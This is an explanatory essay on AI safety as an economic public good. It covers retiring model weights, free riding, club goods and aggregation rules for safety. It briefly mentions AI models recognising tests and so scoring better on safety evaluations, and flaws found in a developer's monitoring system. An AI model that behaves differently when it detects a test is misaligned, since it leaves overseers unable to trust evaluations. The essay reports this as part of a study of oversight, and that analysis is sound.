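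The archive's lawful owner could also misuse the weights. A company short of money might bring back an old model without updating its safeguards against attacks discovered since its retirement. A full safety review before any return to service would address this, and the company could still use the weights for research in the meantime.

Privacy is a firmer reason for deletion because it already has a basis in law. If people can extract personal data from a model and the developer can't remove it, keeping the weights indefinitely could conflict with the GDPR's limit on how long personal data can be stored. European data protection authorities expect developers to consider removing or suppressing personal data after training, which could make deleting the weights unnecessary. Developers would have to determine whether these methods work well enough for each large model.

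Archiving seems better than deletion for most retired models, as long as the weights are encrypted and offline. Cryptographic erasure makes archiving less risky, because the company can destroy the encryption key later if its security weakens or a court orders deletion. Deletion makes more sense when a model has an unusually dangerous ability and its owner can't reliably protect the weights.

### When the weights are public

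The developer of an open-weight model can retire its own service, stop issuing corrections and recommend a successor, but it cannot retire the copies that other organisations run. Each of those organisations decides when to stop using the model and must carry out its own retirement, including handling the personal data in its records.

A clinic with its own copy of a model's weights can carefully test one version and use it for ten years, and no supplier can replace it at 15 days' notice. But once the developer stops looking for new jailbreaks and declines in accuracy, the clinic becomes responsible for noticing them. A developer could help by announcing an end-of-support date when it releases the weights, so that users know how long they can expect corrections.

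### What the law requires

OpenAI and Anthropic set their notice periods through company policy. The AI laws of the EU, California and New York focus on release, security and incidents, and none sets a minimum notice period for retirement or settles whether a developer should keep the weights. In Europe, data protection law places the clearest limits on what an organisation may keep. An organisation also has to check for legal orders to preserve data before it deletes anything.

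The law is less clear about protecting archived weights. The EU's duty to protect models with systemic risk against theft lasts for the whole life cycle, but a model stored on an encrypted disk is no longer in development, on the market or in use. A provider could argue that its duty ended with the service, even though a thief could still run the weights. California's law covers the security of unreleased weights, which arguably include a closed model's archived weights, because the developer never published them. The European Commission could close the gap by stating that the duty lasts until the provider deletes or publishes the weights.

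## Public goods: rivalry, excludability and why too little is supplied

Many AI safety measures benefit people who don't pay for them. A developer pays to monitor its agents, but when a monitor stops an agent from breaking into a government website, much of the benefit goes to the government and the people whose records it holds. A company that weighed only its own costs and benefits would probably monitor less than those people would want. Economists developed a theory of these problems long before AI, using examples such as lighthouses, armies and clean air, which they call public goods.

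### Rivalry and excludability

A good is rivalrous if one person's use of it leaves less for others. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, Sally can't eat a grain of rice that Bob has eaten, but his enjoyment of a Bruckner symphony leaves no less of it for her. A good is excludable if someone can keep others from using it. A landowner can fence off a field, whereas a man who pays for a streetlight can't stop his neighbours from benefiting. Combining the two properties gives four kinds of good, and Blomquist and colleagues offer international examples of each.

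| | Rivalrous | Non-rivalrous |
|---|---|---|
| Excludable | Private good: an oil reserve | Club good: a satellite network |
| Non-excludable | Common-pool resource: fish in the ocean | Public good: a stable climate |

A satellite network can serve one more subscriber without taking anything from the others, at least until it becomes congested. Its operator can exclude anyone who hasn't paid, whereas no country can be excluded from the benefits of a stable climate.

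Two equations in Econlib's *Which Goods Should Be Public* make the difference between private and public goods precise. If X is the total supply and x₁, x₂ and so on are the amounts available to each of n users, then:

private good: x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ = X

public good: x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ = X

Ten people behind a five-metre flood barrier all get five metres of protection, whereas ten people who share ten loaves get only one each. The people behind the barrier also can't choose different amounts of protection. A pacifist likewise receives as much national defence as his neighbours, even if he wants none.

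A good can move from one kind to another when technology or law changes. Anyone with a receiver could once listen to the radio, but digital broadcasters can shut out people who don't pay. Cars are private goods partly because locks are cheap and the police pursue thieves. Some economists have suggested that public provision can itself make a good public, because once the government supplies something to everybody, companies have no reason to invent ways of excluding people. Classifying a good therefore means asking whether people could be excluded in the future, as well as whether they can be today.

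### Public goods and things that are good for the public

In everyday speech, a "public good" often means something worthwhile that everyone should have. The economic term is narrower. The BMJ's *Can covid-19 vaccines be global public goods?* (2021) gives the example of a food bank that feeds everyone who comes. Its food is still excludable, because the staff could turn people away, even if they never would.

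Diplomats argued over this distinction in 2020, when more than 100 countries wanted the World Health Assembly, which governs the World Health Organization, to call Covid vaccines a global public good. According to Developing Economics' *The use and abuse of the phrase global public good* (2020), the United States objected that the term wasn't well defined and proposed "global benefit" instead. The chair of the drafting committee explained that vaccinating whole populations was a global public good but the vaccine itself was not. The final resolution applied the term to extensive immunisation.

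On the strict definition, the chair was right about the vaccine. A dose given to one person can't be given to another, and a company can refuse to sell it. The BMJ article reserves the term for the worldwide eradication of the disease, which would protect everyone. The classification doesn't measure how much vaccines matter. Food is a private good too, and governments have strong reasons to make sure people have enough of it.

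Public goods are also easy to confuse with externalities, the costs or benefits that fall on people outside the decision that causes them. Every public good creates a positive externality because people who paid nothing enjoy it, but not every externality comes from a public good. When a beekeeper's bees pollinate a neighbour's orchard, one identifiable neighbour benefits, so the two can agree on a price or one can buy the other's business. A country that helps to stabilise the climate would have to bargain with nearly 200 governments to reach a similar deal.

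In a commons, such as an ocean fishery, each boat leaves fewer fish for the others and no one can easily keep boats out, so fishermen catch too much. Rules for a commons therefore have to make people take less, unlike rules for a public good, which have to make someone supply more.

### Samuelson's condition

The economist Paul Samuelson set out the modern theory of public goods in 1954. His paper concentrated on non-rivalry, and Richard Musgrave added excludability a few years later. Samuelson described his work as a mathematical version of a theory that Italian, Austrian and Scandinavian writers had developed over the previous 75 years.

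People who buy a private good should continue until one more unit is worth only what it costs. Since a single unit of a public good serves everyone, its value to all the users counts. Supply is therefore efficient when:

sum of all users' marginal benefits = marginal cost

"Marginal" refers to one more unit. Suppose ten countries can pay for disease surveillance, and each values the total supply G at 10 ln G. The natural logarithm, ln, rises more and more slowly, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The next unit is worth about 10/G to each country and 100/G to all ten together. If a unit costs 1, countries acting alone will stop paying when 10/G = 1, which is at a total of 10 units, no matter who paid for them. The efficient level is 100 units, where 100/G = 1.

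All the countries would be better off at that level. If each pays for one of the 10 units, its benefit minus its cost is about 22, compared with about 36 if each pays for ten of the 100 units. But a country that then stopped paying would do even better. The total would fall to 90 units, so that country would lose about 1 in benefits and save 10. The other nine would also lose about 1 each. This is free riding, which means benefiting from a good without helping to pay for it. Each of the ten has the same incentive to stop paying, and if all of them act on it, supply falls back to 10 units.

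The gap grows with the number of countries. Two such countries would need 20 units and 190 would need 1,900, but countries acting separately would stop at a total of 10 in both cases. The numbers depend on the formula, but the cause of the shortfall is more general. A country that considers only its own share of the benefit ignores what the others would gain.

Free riding can prevent any supply of a good that must be provided in full or not at all. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a radio station costs 150, and Bob and Sally would each pay up to 100 for it. If they split the cost, each gains 25. If Sally pays for the whole station, she loses 50 and Bob gains 100. Each therefore does better by not paying, whatever the other does. As a result, neither pays and the station never goes on air, though both would have been glad to pay half.

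### Privileged groups and their free riders

The economist Mancur Olson described an exception in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He called a group "privileged" if at least one member would gain enough from a public good to supply it even if they had to pay the full cost. Bob and Sally aren't a privileged group because neither would spend 150 on something worth 100 to them. If Sally valued the station at 200, she would build it herself and Bob would listen for free.

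Now suppose that one large country values disease surveillance at 46 ln G and nine small ones value it at 6 ln G each. Since 46 + 9 × 6 = 100, the ten together value it as much as before, and the optimum is still 100 units. The large country pays until 46/G = 1, so it supplies 46 units. Another unit is then worth 6/46, or about 0.13, to each small country, so the small ones supply nothing. The total is more than four times what the equal countries supplied when they acted alone, but less than half the optimum.

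Strictly speaking, the ten equal countries were also a privileged group, because any of them would have bought ten units if the others had bought none. But since they were equal, each could hope that another would pay. The large country can't hope for that, because everyone knows it will pay anyway. Olson called this the exploitation of the great by the small. If a small country bought five units, the large one would buy 41 instead of 46, and the total wouldn't change.

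The small countries would refuse to pay in proportion to their benefit, though that might seem fair. The large country would pay 46 and each of the others 6, but going from 46 units to 100 is worth only about 4.7 to a small country, so it would rather keep its free ride. The small countries will agree only if the large one pays for more than 58 units, 12 more than it buys on its own. The large country would still gain, since the extra supply is worth about 36 to it, but its voters might well ask why they should pay more so that others can pay so little.

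Blomquist and colleagues suggest that states could act as a privileged group for AI safety. A great power might set and enforce standards mainly to protect itself or its technological lead, and other countries would benefit. Blomquist and colleagues also warn that great powers acting separately could intensify the race between them and so reduce the benefit. Even without a race, a great power might supply too little safety, since in the example the country that gained most from the good supplied less than half of the efficient amount. The supply in the example is also the sum of all contributions, but for some goods it depends only on the smallest or the largest one.

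### What makes a public good global

Public goods differ in how far they reach. A fire brigade in Lower Manhattan does nothing for Californians, and an army normally protects one country. In 1999, Inge Kaul, Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern edited a book for the United Nations Development Programme that applied public goods theory to problems no country could solve alone. Kaul and Ronald Mendoza later defined global public goods as those with "benefits that extend to all countries, people and generations". This definition appears in *Financing Global Public Goods at Scale* (2026), a policy brief from Club de Madrid, a forum of former heads of state and government.

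Globalisation made the idea attractive. People often associate it with private business such as trade and investment, but Kaul, Conceição and colleagues, in *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?*, argue that it also makes people's lives more interdependent, so that an event in one place can have effects around the world. An International Task Force on Global Public Goods began work in 2003 and reported in 2006. *Global Public Goods*, a paper from the East Asian Bureau of Economic Research, gives the six priorities it chose:

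- preventing infectious diseases from emerging and spreading
- tackling climate change
- keeping the international financial system stable
- strengthening the international trading system
- achieving peace and security
- generating knowledge

Not all of these fit the textbook definition. Countries can shut another country out of trade, for instance, so an open trading system looks more like a club good. Kaul and her co-authors deliberately widened the concept to include goods that are public "by design", because governments choose to make them available to all. Schools and health services can qualify on this view, even though providers could easily turn people away.

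The wider concept is a better description of what governments do than the textbook one, which very few goods meet in full. But it loses some of the theory's explanatory power, because the theory's reason to expect free riding is that nobody can be excluded from the good. If a government could exclude people and decides not to, it has made a political choice, and something else has to explain why others don't contribute. Long and Woolley (2009), in *Global Public Goods*, criticise the UN's use of the concept and note that people had applied it to everything from the environment to financial stability.

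### Why nobody can tax the world

Within a country, the usual answer to free riding is taxation. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the state should maintain public works that benefit society greatly but could never repay a private investor. John Stuart Mill added that nobody would build lighthouses out of self-interest unless the state imposed a compulsory levy, because passing ships couldn't otherwise be made to pay. Britain often got around this by charging ships when they used its ports, which, unlike the light, could be denied to those who didn't pay.

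No authority can impose such a levy on countries. The IMF points out that global institutions often lack the legal power to regulate or tax, and that many of the governments they deal with struggle to provide public goods even at home. The economist William Nordhaus called this lack of authority over countries the "Westphalian dilemma", after the treaties of 1648 associated with state sovereignty. Unlike a majority of citizens, who can make a reluctant minority pay taxes, a majority of countries generally can't bind one that refuses, so governments have to rely on treaties. The IMF describes the Paris Agreement on climate change as both a success and a sign of how limited coordination is. Rich countries promised poorer ones $100 billion a year under the agreement, but the United States was able to leave in 2020.

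A world government would still have to find out how much each country valued the good. If it charged countries according to what they said, they would have a reason to understate their benefits. Samuelson recognised that people might give such false signals. Economists designed the Groves-Clarke mechanism to give participants a reason to report honestly. Each participant reports the value they place on the good minus their share of the cost. If the reports total zero or more, the project goes ahead, and each participant receives the total of the others' reports, or pays the shortfall if that total is negative.

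Bob and Sally each value the radio station at 100 and would owe 75, so each would honestly report a net benefit of 25. Neither gains by lying, because a person's report can change whether the station goes ahead but not the size of that person's payment. However, the organiser has to give Bob and Sally 25 each, which together is a third of the station's price. The payments get larger as more participants join, and it is hard to imagine who would fund them for 190 governments.

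### When people cooperate anyway

Researchers find more cooperation than the theory predicts. In a typical experiment, ten students receive €10 each and secretly decide how much to put into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally. A student who puts in €1 gets only 20 cents back, so a purely selfish player contributes nothing. Each student ends up with €10 if nobody contributes and €20 if everyone gives everything, but a single free rider among nine students who give everything would have €28.

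Contributions in such experiments usually total between 40% and 60% of the amount that would be best for the group. They fall when the same students play repeatedly, though never to zero, and rise when the players can talk face to face. One explanation is that many people are willing to contribute as long as others do. They start generously, notice the free riders and give less in the next round. If so, it helps to show people that others are paying. During a public radio station's fundraising campaign, callers pledged more when they heard about another donor's large gift.

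Outside the laboratory, too, contributions displace each other less than in the example of the large country. Two studies of public radio found that each dollar of government spending reduced private donations by only 12 to 19 cents, rather than the full dollar the example implies.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, showed that people can also organise cooperation without a state. She studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had maintained for generations under their own rules. The users watched one another and often punished a first offence only lightly. Most of her cases were common-pool resources, but their users also had to solve a public-goods problem, because everyone benefits from rules and patrols whether or not they help provide them.

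It is uncertain how far these findings apply to countries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, social norms and altruism should work better among neighbours than between people on opposite sides of the world. A government may also have little idea of what happens in a foreign laboratory, whereas a fisherman can see his neighbour's catch. The students also risked only €10 of someone else's money. But there are fewer than 200 governments, they deal with one another year after year, and their diplomats talk face to face. These conditions make cooperation easier, so the prediction that every country will free ride is probably too pessimistic.

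### The state as a repairer of markets

Some critics object to the public goods framework. In the standard theory, the government steps in because the market has failed, and it usually pays for something that companies wouldn't otherwise produce enough of. The critics argue that this view reduces the state to repairing markets and buying their products, and distracts from who owns the technology and who sets the price.

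They developed this argument during the struggle over Covid vaccines. By September 2020, countries with 13% of the world's population had already bought more than half the expected supply of the leading vaccine candidates, according to the charity Oxfam. Calling the vaccine a global public good put obligations on governments, but not on the companies that held the patents and manufacturing knowledge. It also treated the problem mainly as a lack of money, when there weren't enough doses for everyone at any price. India and South Africa instead proposed suspending intellectual property rights on Covid technologies for the duration of the pandemic, which would have directly reduced the companies' control.

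The objection is strong against the way diplomats used the term, but weaker against Samuelson's condition, which applies whoever produces the good. A state could build its own vaccine factory and still use the condition to decide how much disease control to aim for. But the condition doesn't determine who should pay or who should be supplied first in a shortage. In both examples with ten countries, the optimum was 100 units, although the benefits were spread very differently. Even at the optimum, some people may be worse off than before, and economists often ask only whether the winners could compensate them, not whether they will.

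International politics also involves more than supplying goods that everyone already wants. *Global Policymaking* takes up the argument of Andrew Hurrell, a scholar of international relations, that global governance "cannot be reduced to the provision of international public goods". Countries may disagree about what counts as a benefit. The ten countries in the example all wanted more disease surveillance and differed only in how much they would pay for it. If one of them had regarded foreign health inspectors as spies, its number in the formula would have been negative, and more money from the others might not have changed its mind.

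## Which parts of AI safety are public goods

Whether AI safety is a public good depends on what "AI safety" means. Everyone may benefit from a lower risk of an AI catastrophe, but a safety researcher who works full-time for one laboratory can't also work for another. The people who began to call AI safety a global public good in 2024 meant different things by it, including safety methods, scientific knowledge, the ability to govern AI, and AI itself.

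### The statements of 2024 and 2025

Researchers from Chinese academic and government institutions released a working report, *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Blomquist and colleagues, who compared it with three later documents, say it is mainly about governance. The report covered safety, reliability and fairness, and proposed that countries share the ability to govern AI as a public good. One country can learn from another's rules without making them less useful, as regulators have done in aviation and nuclear safety.

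At a forum during the same conference, Wei Kai of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology used the term more narrowly. According to Concordia AI, the social enterprise that hosted the forum, he argued that independent testers provide a public good because they can reduce the industry's safety costs.

The scientists who met in Venice that September argued in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) that the world must recognise AI safety as a global public good because the risks from AI are global. They didn't discuss rivalry or exclusion. Blomquist and colleagues interpret them as claiming that safety protocols and verification methods are public goods. Their reading fits the scientists' proposals, which include safety cases for the most capable models and research into checking developers' claims, but the statement applies the term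 to AI safety as a whole.

Two more documents appeared that month, around the UN General Assembly. In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI wrote that pooling scientific knowledge would enable "joint investment in a global public good", by which it meant the knowledge. *The Manhattan Declaration on Inclusive Global Scientific Understanding of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had 21 signatories, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Blomquist and colleagues also classify it as a claim about scientific knowledge. Most of its ten points concern research and cooperation, but the term appears only once, in the heading "Fostering AI as a global public good", above a passage on health, education and human rights. The press took the heading literally, as in GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a “global public good”*.

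Whether AI itself is a public good is a separate question. Jiang Tianjiao (2026), a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, argues that AI should be a public resource for common development, and recommends open-source code and wider sharing of technology. A closed model is a club good because another country can use it without depleting it, but its developer or a government can refuse access, as the United States did in June 2026 when it barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models. An open-weight model is closer to a public good, although the chips and electricity needed to run it are rivalrous. Publishing a powerful model's weights makes AI more of a public good but may make safety harder to supply.

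Blomquist and colleagues published their comparison in March 2025. The 16 authors came from institutions including Oxford, Tsinghua University and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They listed seven candidates for the public good, including controllable AI systems, shared knowledge, human agency and a fair chance to develop AI, and deliberately didn't choose between them. Some entries describe the world as the authors would like it to be. For example, they call the capacity to develop AI non-excludable because basic capabilities are "available to all", but companies and governments can withhold both chips and models.

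Their distinction between a core good and the tools for supplying it is more useful. A stable climate is a public good, although the wind turbines that help supply it are not. Likewise, a lower risk from AI could be a public good even if the staff, chips and software that reduce it are not.

### The argument and its first two premises

The argument for international action has four steps:

1. The benefits of AI safety are non-rivalrous, so one country's protection leaves no less for others.
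2. Nobody can be excluded from these benefits.
3. Companies and countries acting separately therefore supply too little safety.
4. Countries therefore need to provide it together.

The scientists in Venice argued almost directly from global risks to global governance, and the first two premises supply the missing steps. If either premise is false for some part of safety, the argument is much weaker for that part. For instance, a company that can charge everyone who benefits from a safety measure has a good reason to supply it. The later steps need separate support, because a large country might pay for much of a public good by itself, and countries might fail to agree on anything better.

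AI safety best fits the definition of a public good when it means a lower risk of a catastrophe that would cross borders. Suppose better control of AI agents cuts the yearly chance of a worldwide computer failure from 2% to 1%. A country of 5 million people and one of 500 million both get the lower risk, and neither country's benefit reduces the other's. The developers couldn't withhold it from a country that paid nothing or one that had opposed the controls.

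Much of this safety consists of not causing harm. A company could avoid endangering strangers by not building a dangerous model, much as a factory could stop polluting a river by closing. Economists can also describe the danger as a negative externality of AI development, and the efficient level of safety is the same on either description. But calling safety a public good may suggest that everyone who benefits should pay for it, rather than the developers who create the danger. Blomquist and colleagues therefore worry that the language of public goods could weaken the accountability of leading developers and states.

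### Testing the parts of AI safety

| Part of AI safety | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lower risk of a cross-border catastrophe | Public good | Every country gets the reduction, and nobody can withhold it |
| Published research | Public good | Any number of people can use a finding, and its authors can't take it back |
| Evaluation tools | Public good if published, club good if not | Copying software costs almost nothing, but its owner can keep it private, and some tests lose value once they are public |
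| Incident data | Club good until someone publishes it | Many organisations can learn from one incident, but the company involved can hide it |
| Rules and procedures for governing AI | Public good on paper, private good in practice | Any country can copy a published rule, but an inspector can visit only one company at a time |
| Safeguards in one company's product | Mixed | Customers get some protection that others don't, but strangers also benefit |
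| Expert staff | Private good | Time spent on one project isn't available for another, and employers decide who gets it |
| Computing power | Private good | A chip running one job can't run another at full speed, and its owner can refuse access |

Only the first two rows fully satisfy both premises. Published research protects people only if developers use it. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, reports that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. It describes the science of protecting children from AI-generated sexual images as comparatively mature, and the main obstacles as a lack of common standards, limited adoption, and safeguards that people can easily remove.

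Software that organises a test keeps its value when people share it widely, as Blomquist and colleagues say of evaluation tools in general. One example is AI Verify, a toolkit that Singapore has shared with industry. Test questions may lose value once published, because a model may learn the answers in training. That possibility led OpenAI to rebuild ExploitBench. Evaluators therefore have a good reason to keep some questions secret, even though this prevents outsiders from checking the test.

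Independent testing, Wei's example, combines private and public goods. An evaluator who spends three weeks on one company's model can't spend the same weeks on another's, and can charge for the work. But once the evaluator publishes the findings, customers, regulators and rival developers can use them. Wei's claim holds for published findings but not for a confidential report that only the paying company sees.

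Incident data could also be a public good, but the company that reports an incident bears the embarrassment and perhaps the legal costs, while others learn from its mistake. In August 2026, OpenAI had information about the Medicare breach that Australia could have used but Services Australia didn't have. A law can require companies to report such information to a regulator, but the information becomes a public good only if the regulator publishes enough for other developers and possible victims to act on.

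Staff and computing power limit what a country can do with the public goods it receives. It could download every published test and still have nobody who can run them on a frontier model. Blomquist and colleagues note that this expertise is still concentrated in a few institutions and regions. To use free knowledge, a government therefore has to compete with AI companies for people and chips, often at prices those companies set.

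### When customers pay for safety

Companies have private reasons to make their products safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot gives a customer wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The mistake may damage the agency's reputation, so the agency will pay something to prevent it. If all AI safety worked this way, the market would supply much of it.

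Tsoy analyses a market in which one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first chooses how much to invest in the model's safety. The firms then negotiate their fees with the provider, add safety training for their own purposes and compete for customers. For each unit a firm sells, its cost before the provider's fee is:

cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here k is the amount of safety training data the firm adds, and n is the amount the provider has used. The cost with a perfectly trained model would be a, and b measures how much a firm loses when training is imperfect. A higher β means costs respond more strongly to extra data. The value of ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps less with travel bookings than the agency's own data.

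A firm that cuts its costs can take business from its competitors, so each firm invests more than would maximise the industry's total profit. Suppose there are five firms, β is 1, and the firms' products are halfway between unrelated and interchangeable. If safety is k + n^ρ, the total useful training from both sources, Tsoy's formulas imply that each firm reaches a safety level about 53% above the level that maximises the industry's profit, as long as the firms add training of their own.

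Competing firms invest more in safety than they would if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit, but this may still be too little. In the same example, safety ends up about 3% below the level that is best for firms and customers together, and Tsoy's measure of that level doesn't directly count the harm that accidents do to customers. Fiercer competition can also lower total investment in safety, because it reduces the profits that make safety worth paying for. If the five products hardly competed at all, each firm would choose about 31% more safety than in the example.

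The provider's work benefits every firm, but the provider recovers only part of the gain through fees, so it invests too little. If it has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription, and ρ is 0.5, it invests about a quarter of the amount best for the industry. If the firms already do their own safety training, they make up the difference and customers get the same safety, but each firm pays separately for work the provider could have done once for all of them. If the firms do no safety training, the shortfall makes the products less safe.

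The firms would pay the provider more if they could act together, but each negotiates alone. In this market, the provider's safety work is a club good, and the firms that use it have a free-rider problem. Tsoy finds that a regulator could raise safety by requiring a minimum level, or could subsidise the provider's work. A very strict minimum might leave the firms or the provider with too little profit to continue.

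Tsoy's results are a good reason not to treat every chatbot error as a global problem. But they apply to frequent, lower-impact errors, and Tsoy explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. They also assume one provider, similar firms and an AI model that doesn't drive any of them out of business. Most importantly, they depend on the travel agency losing something when it harms a customer. If a criminal uses the same model to defraud a stranger, the victim isn't the developer's customer and can't withhold business from it.

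Anthropic's strict classifiers for Claude Fable 5 protect non-customers as well as customers, but only customers lose out when the classifiers block harmless work. A company that considered only its customers would probably choose a looser setting. This extra protection for non-customers is the public part of a product's safety, and customers have little reason to pay for it.

### When safety research improves capabilities

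Safety research can make AI more powerful, so a country that shares it may help its rivals. The scientists in Venice asked states to treat safety as an area of cooperation, separate from their competition over capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues doubt that they can always separate the two. They consider these kinds of work clearly separable from advances in capability:

- tools that detect harmful or discriminatory content
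- protocols for testing safety
- plans for responding to incidents and standards for documentation
- tools for auditing and explaining a model's behaviour
- shutdown mechanisms and access controls

Other work is entangled with capabilities:

- alignment research that requires an advanced understanding of AI
- evaluations that require sophisticated reasoning by AI
- improvements in reliability that also make a system perform better
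- scalable oversight, or ways for people to supervise AI whose work they can't easily check themselves

The boundary is hard to draw even for Blomquist and colleagues, who put evaluations on both lists. They use interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, as their example of safety work that could lead to riskier applications, but later include interpretability tools among the work that can credibly be separated. Companies and governments would probably have to judge each result individually. For example, a method for detecting hidden instructions in a web page might be safe to share, but any competitor would want a discovery that makes agents reliable enough to work unsupervised for a week.

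Knowledge remains strictly non-rivalrous despite entanglement, because a country that shares a technique can use it as well as before. But the country loses its lead, and a government that values that lead highly will guard the technique. Blomquist and colleagues conclude that competition between states can undermine the public character of particular safety measures, though not of safety itself. Other countries still benefit if a rival's models are safer.

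The *Singapore Consensus* is more optimistic about sharing. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues argue that countries can agree on research priorities and share much of what they learn "at little to no competitive cost", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. People from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei contributed, so staff at competing companies were able to agree on a list of problems. But sharing a list of problems reveals much less than sharing solutions would, and the exception for intellectual property could cover much of what frontier developers know.

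Entanglement also makes progress on safety hard to measure. If general ability is enough to do well on a safety test, a developer can build a more capable model and advertise it as a safer one, which is called safetywashing. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks were closely correlated with models' general capabilities. An international fund that rewarded higher scores on such tests could pay companies for general capabilities they were already selling.

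Models are getting better at recognising tests, which is another reason to distrust good scores. The *Singapore Consensus* adds that developers increasingly use AI to carry out the evaluations. A stronger model may score better because it is safer, knows more, or has recognised the test. A test is more informative if a more capable model would normally do worse on it. OpenAI's check for attacks on surrounding systems is an example, since a model that is better at hacking has more ways to fail it. Greater skill alone wouldn't explain why Astra made no such attack, but recognising the test could.

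### When secrecy creates a club

A safety method becomes a club good, still non-rivalrous but now excludable, when a company treats it as a trade secret or a government classifies it. Blomquist and colleagues expect major AI powers to resist sharing safety advances they see as a strategic advantage. Smaller restrictions also turn safety knowledge into a club good. METR and Redwood Research found mistakes in OpenAI's monitoring system that other developers may well have made too, but those developers could read only a broad summary.

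People outside a company can benefit from its safety methods even if it keeps them secret. If a company uses a secret method to keep its agents from attacking outside computers, the owners of those computers are safer whether or not they know about it. But secrecy keeps other developers from copying the method, so the world loses the protection that would have added. A club of leading companies that shared such methods among themselves could provide much of that protection, since they build the most capable models. But open-weight models are not far behind, so developers outside the club could soon have models that need the same safeguards without knowing how to build them.

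Some information is safer if only a few people have it at first. A detailed report on an unfixed software flaw helps attackers as well as defenders, so whoever finds the flaw should usually tell the people who can fix it and publish the details later. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries could do something similar for AI safety, sharing the main principles of a method while protecting sensitive details. Such an intermediary would need access to the secrets of competing companies and perhaps of rival governments. It would also need a publication deadline or regular outside review, because people who already have the information have little reason to release it.

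## How contributions combine: total effort, weakest link and best shot

A group of careful AI companies can share their best safety methods and still leave the world exposed to one careless developer outside the group. How much that developer matters depends on the aggregation rule, the way contributions combine into the total supply of a good. Under total effort, contributions add up, as countries' payments for disease surveillance do. Under weakest link, the smallest contribution sets the supply, just as the weakest link sets the strength of a chain. Under best shot, one success is enough, as when scientists invent a vaccine.

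### The sum, the minimum and the maximum

Economists had traditionally assumed that a community's supply of a public good was the sum of what its members contributed. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983), the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared that rule with two others. If X is the supply that everyone enjoys and x₁ to xₙ are the contributions of n members, then:

total effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

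weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

best shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian illustrates the rules with a city's defences. If a wall's strength depends on the builders' combined work, their efforts add up. If attackers climb over the lowest section, only the smallest effort counts. If the city has several walls and its defence depends on the highest, only the greatest effort counts.

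In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to global public goods, calling them aggregate efforts, weakest links and single best efforts. He adds mutual restraint, where states agree on what not to do, and coordination, where they agree on a common standard, such as one for measuring time.

Greenhouse gas emissions are a total-effort problem, because the climate responds to the world's total, wherever the gas came from. Smallpox eradication was a weakest-link problem, because the disease could spread again from any country that still had it. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* argues that smallpox would still exist if nobody had isolated that patient and vaccinated his contacts. Its example of a best shot is an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years. A country that deflected it would save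 all the others.

The non-use of nuclear weapons is a standard case of mutual restraint, in which countries supply a public good by refraining from an action. They don't need a shared budget, but each may be tempted to stop complying. The term "mutual restraint" describes what contributors do and doesn't specify how their contributions combine. For nuclear weapons, the combination resembles the minimum rule, since an attack by one country would end the record of non-use.

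### Free riding, trust and control

Under the sum rule, the main problem is free riding, as with the ten equal countries that stopped at 10 units of disease surveillance when 100 would have been best. Barrett's chapter in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) describes a further problem with emissions. If some countries make their industries pay to pollute less, production can move elsewhere and raise emissions there. A country that acts alone may therefore lose business and reduce global emissions by less than it cuts its own.

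The ten countries would have much less reason to free ride under the minimum rule, where the supply equals the smallest contribution, because a country that gives less than the others lowers the supply for itself too. Suppose each country still values a supply of G at 10 ln G and pays 1 per unit it contributes. If nine countries contribute 10 units each, the tenth will want to do the same. Ten units each is also the efficient level. Raising the minimum by one unit costs 10, because every country has to add a unit, and at that level the next unit is worth 100/10, or 10, to all of them together. Varian finds that private choice matches the best outcome in this way for any number of identical contributors.

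Countries may contribute too little if they don't trust each other to contribute more. If nine countries contribute only 3 units, the tenth would waste its money by giving more, so all ten could get stuck at 3. Each would then gain about 8 after costs, compared with 13 if they had all contributed 10. Gudmundsson and Hougaard (2026), in *Smart contracts and reaction-function games*, cite many experiments in which players of such games failed to reach the best outcome, because a player who expects someone else to contribute little has reason to do the same. They suggest that each player commit in advance to match the others' lowest contribution.

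A legal standard of care could serve a similar purpose. In Varian's model, anyone who falls below the standard has to pay for the others' losses if the system fails. Each party then does best by meeting the standard as long as the others do, and all of them know what level of care to expect.

Other experiments gave more encouraging results. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed their prediction that people free ride least under the minimum rule and most under the maximum. Their players moved in turn, so the second player didn't have to guess what the first would contribute, which probably explains much of the difference. AI developers that openly commit to strong safeguards might likewise make it easier for others to match them, provided the others want a safer outcome.

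Trust doesn't help a country that is unable to contribute. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007) argues that free riding shouldn't have threatened eradication, but that some countries lacked the capacity to eliminate the disease and needed help. Smallpox killed 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967, and the estimated gain from ending it was $1.35 billion a year. International assistance totalled about $98 million. The United States alone gained about $150 million a year, mainly because it could stop vaccinating, so it could have paid for all the assistance and recovered the money within a year of success. Yet Barrett calls the voluntary contributions "miserly", and the programme nearly failed.

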